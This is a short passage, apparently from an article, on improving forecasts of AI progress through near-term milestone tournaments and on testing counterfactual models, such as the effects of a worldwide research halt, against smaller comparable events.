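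To collect enough results, forecasters need questions that resolve soon. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead. They cite a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast much better than the rest. Practice may also help. In an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, the AI specialists' probabilities had become more accurate, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

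Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that skill at forecasting next year may not carry over to the 2030s. Forecasters can also take a model of what would follow from a decision nobody made and test it on smaller events of the same kind. For example, a model that predicts the effects of a worldwide halt should also predict how far a single developer falls behind its rivals when it cuts its own research compute.
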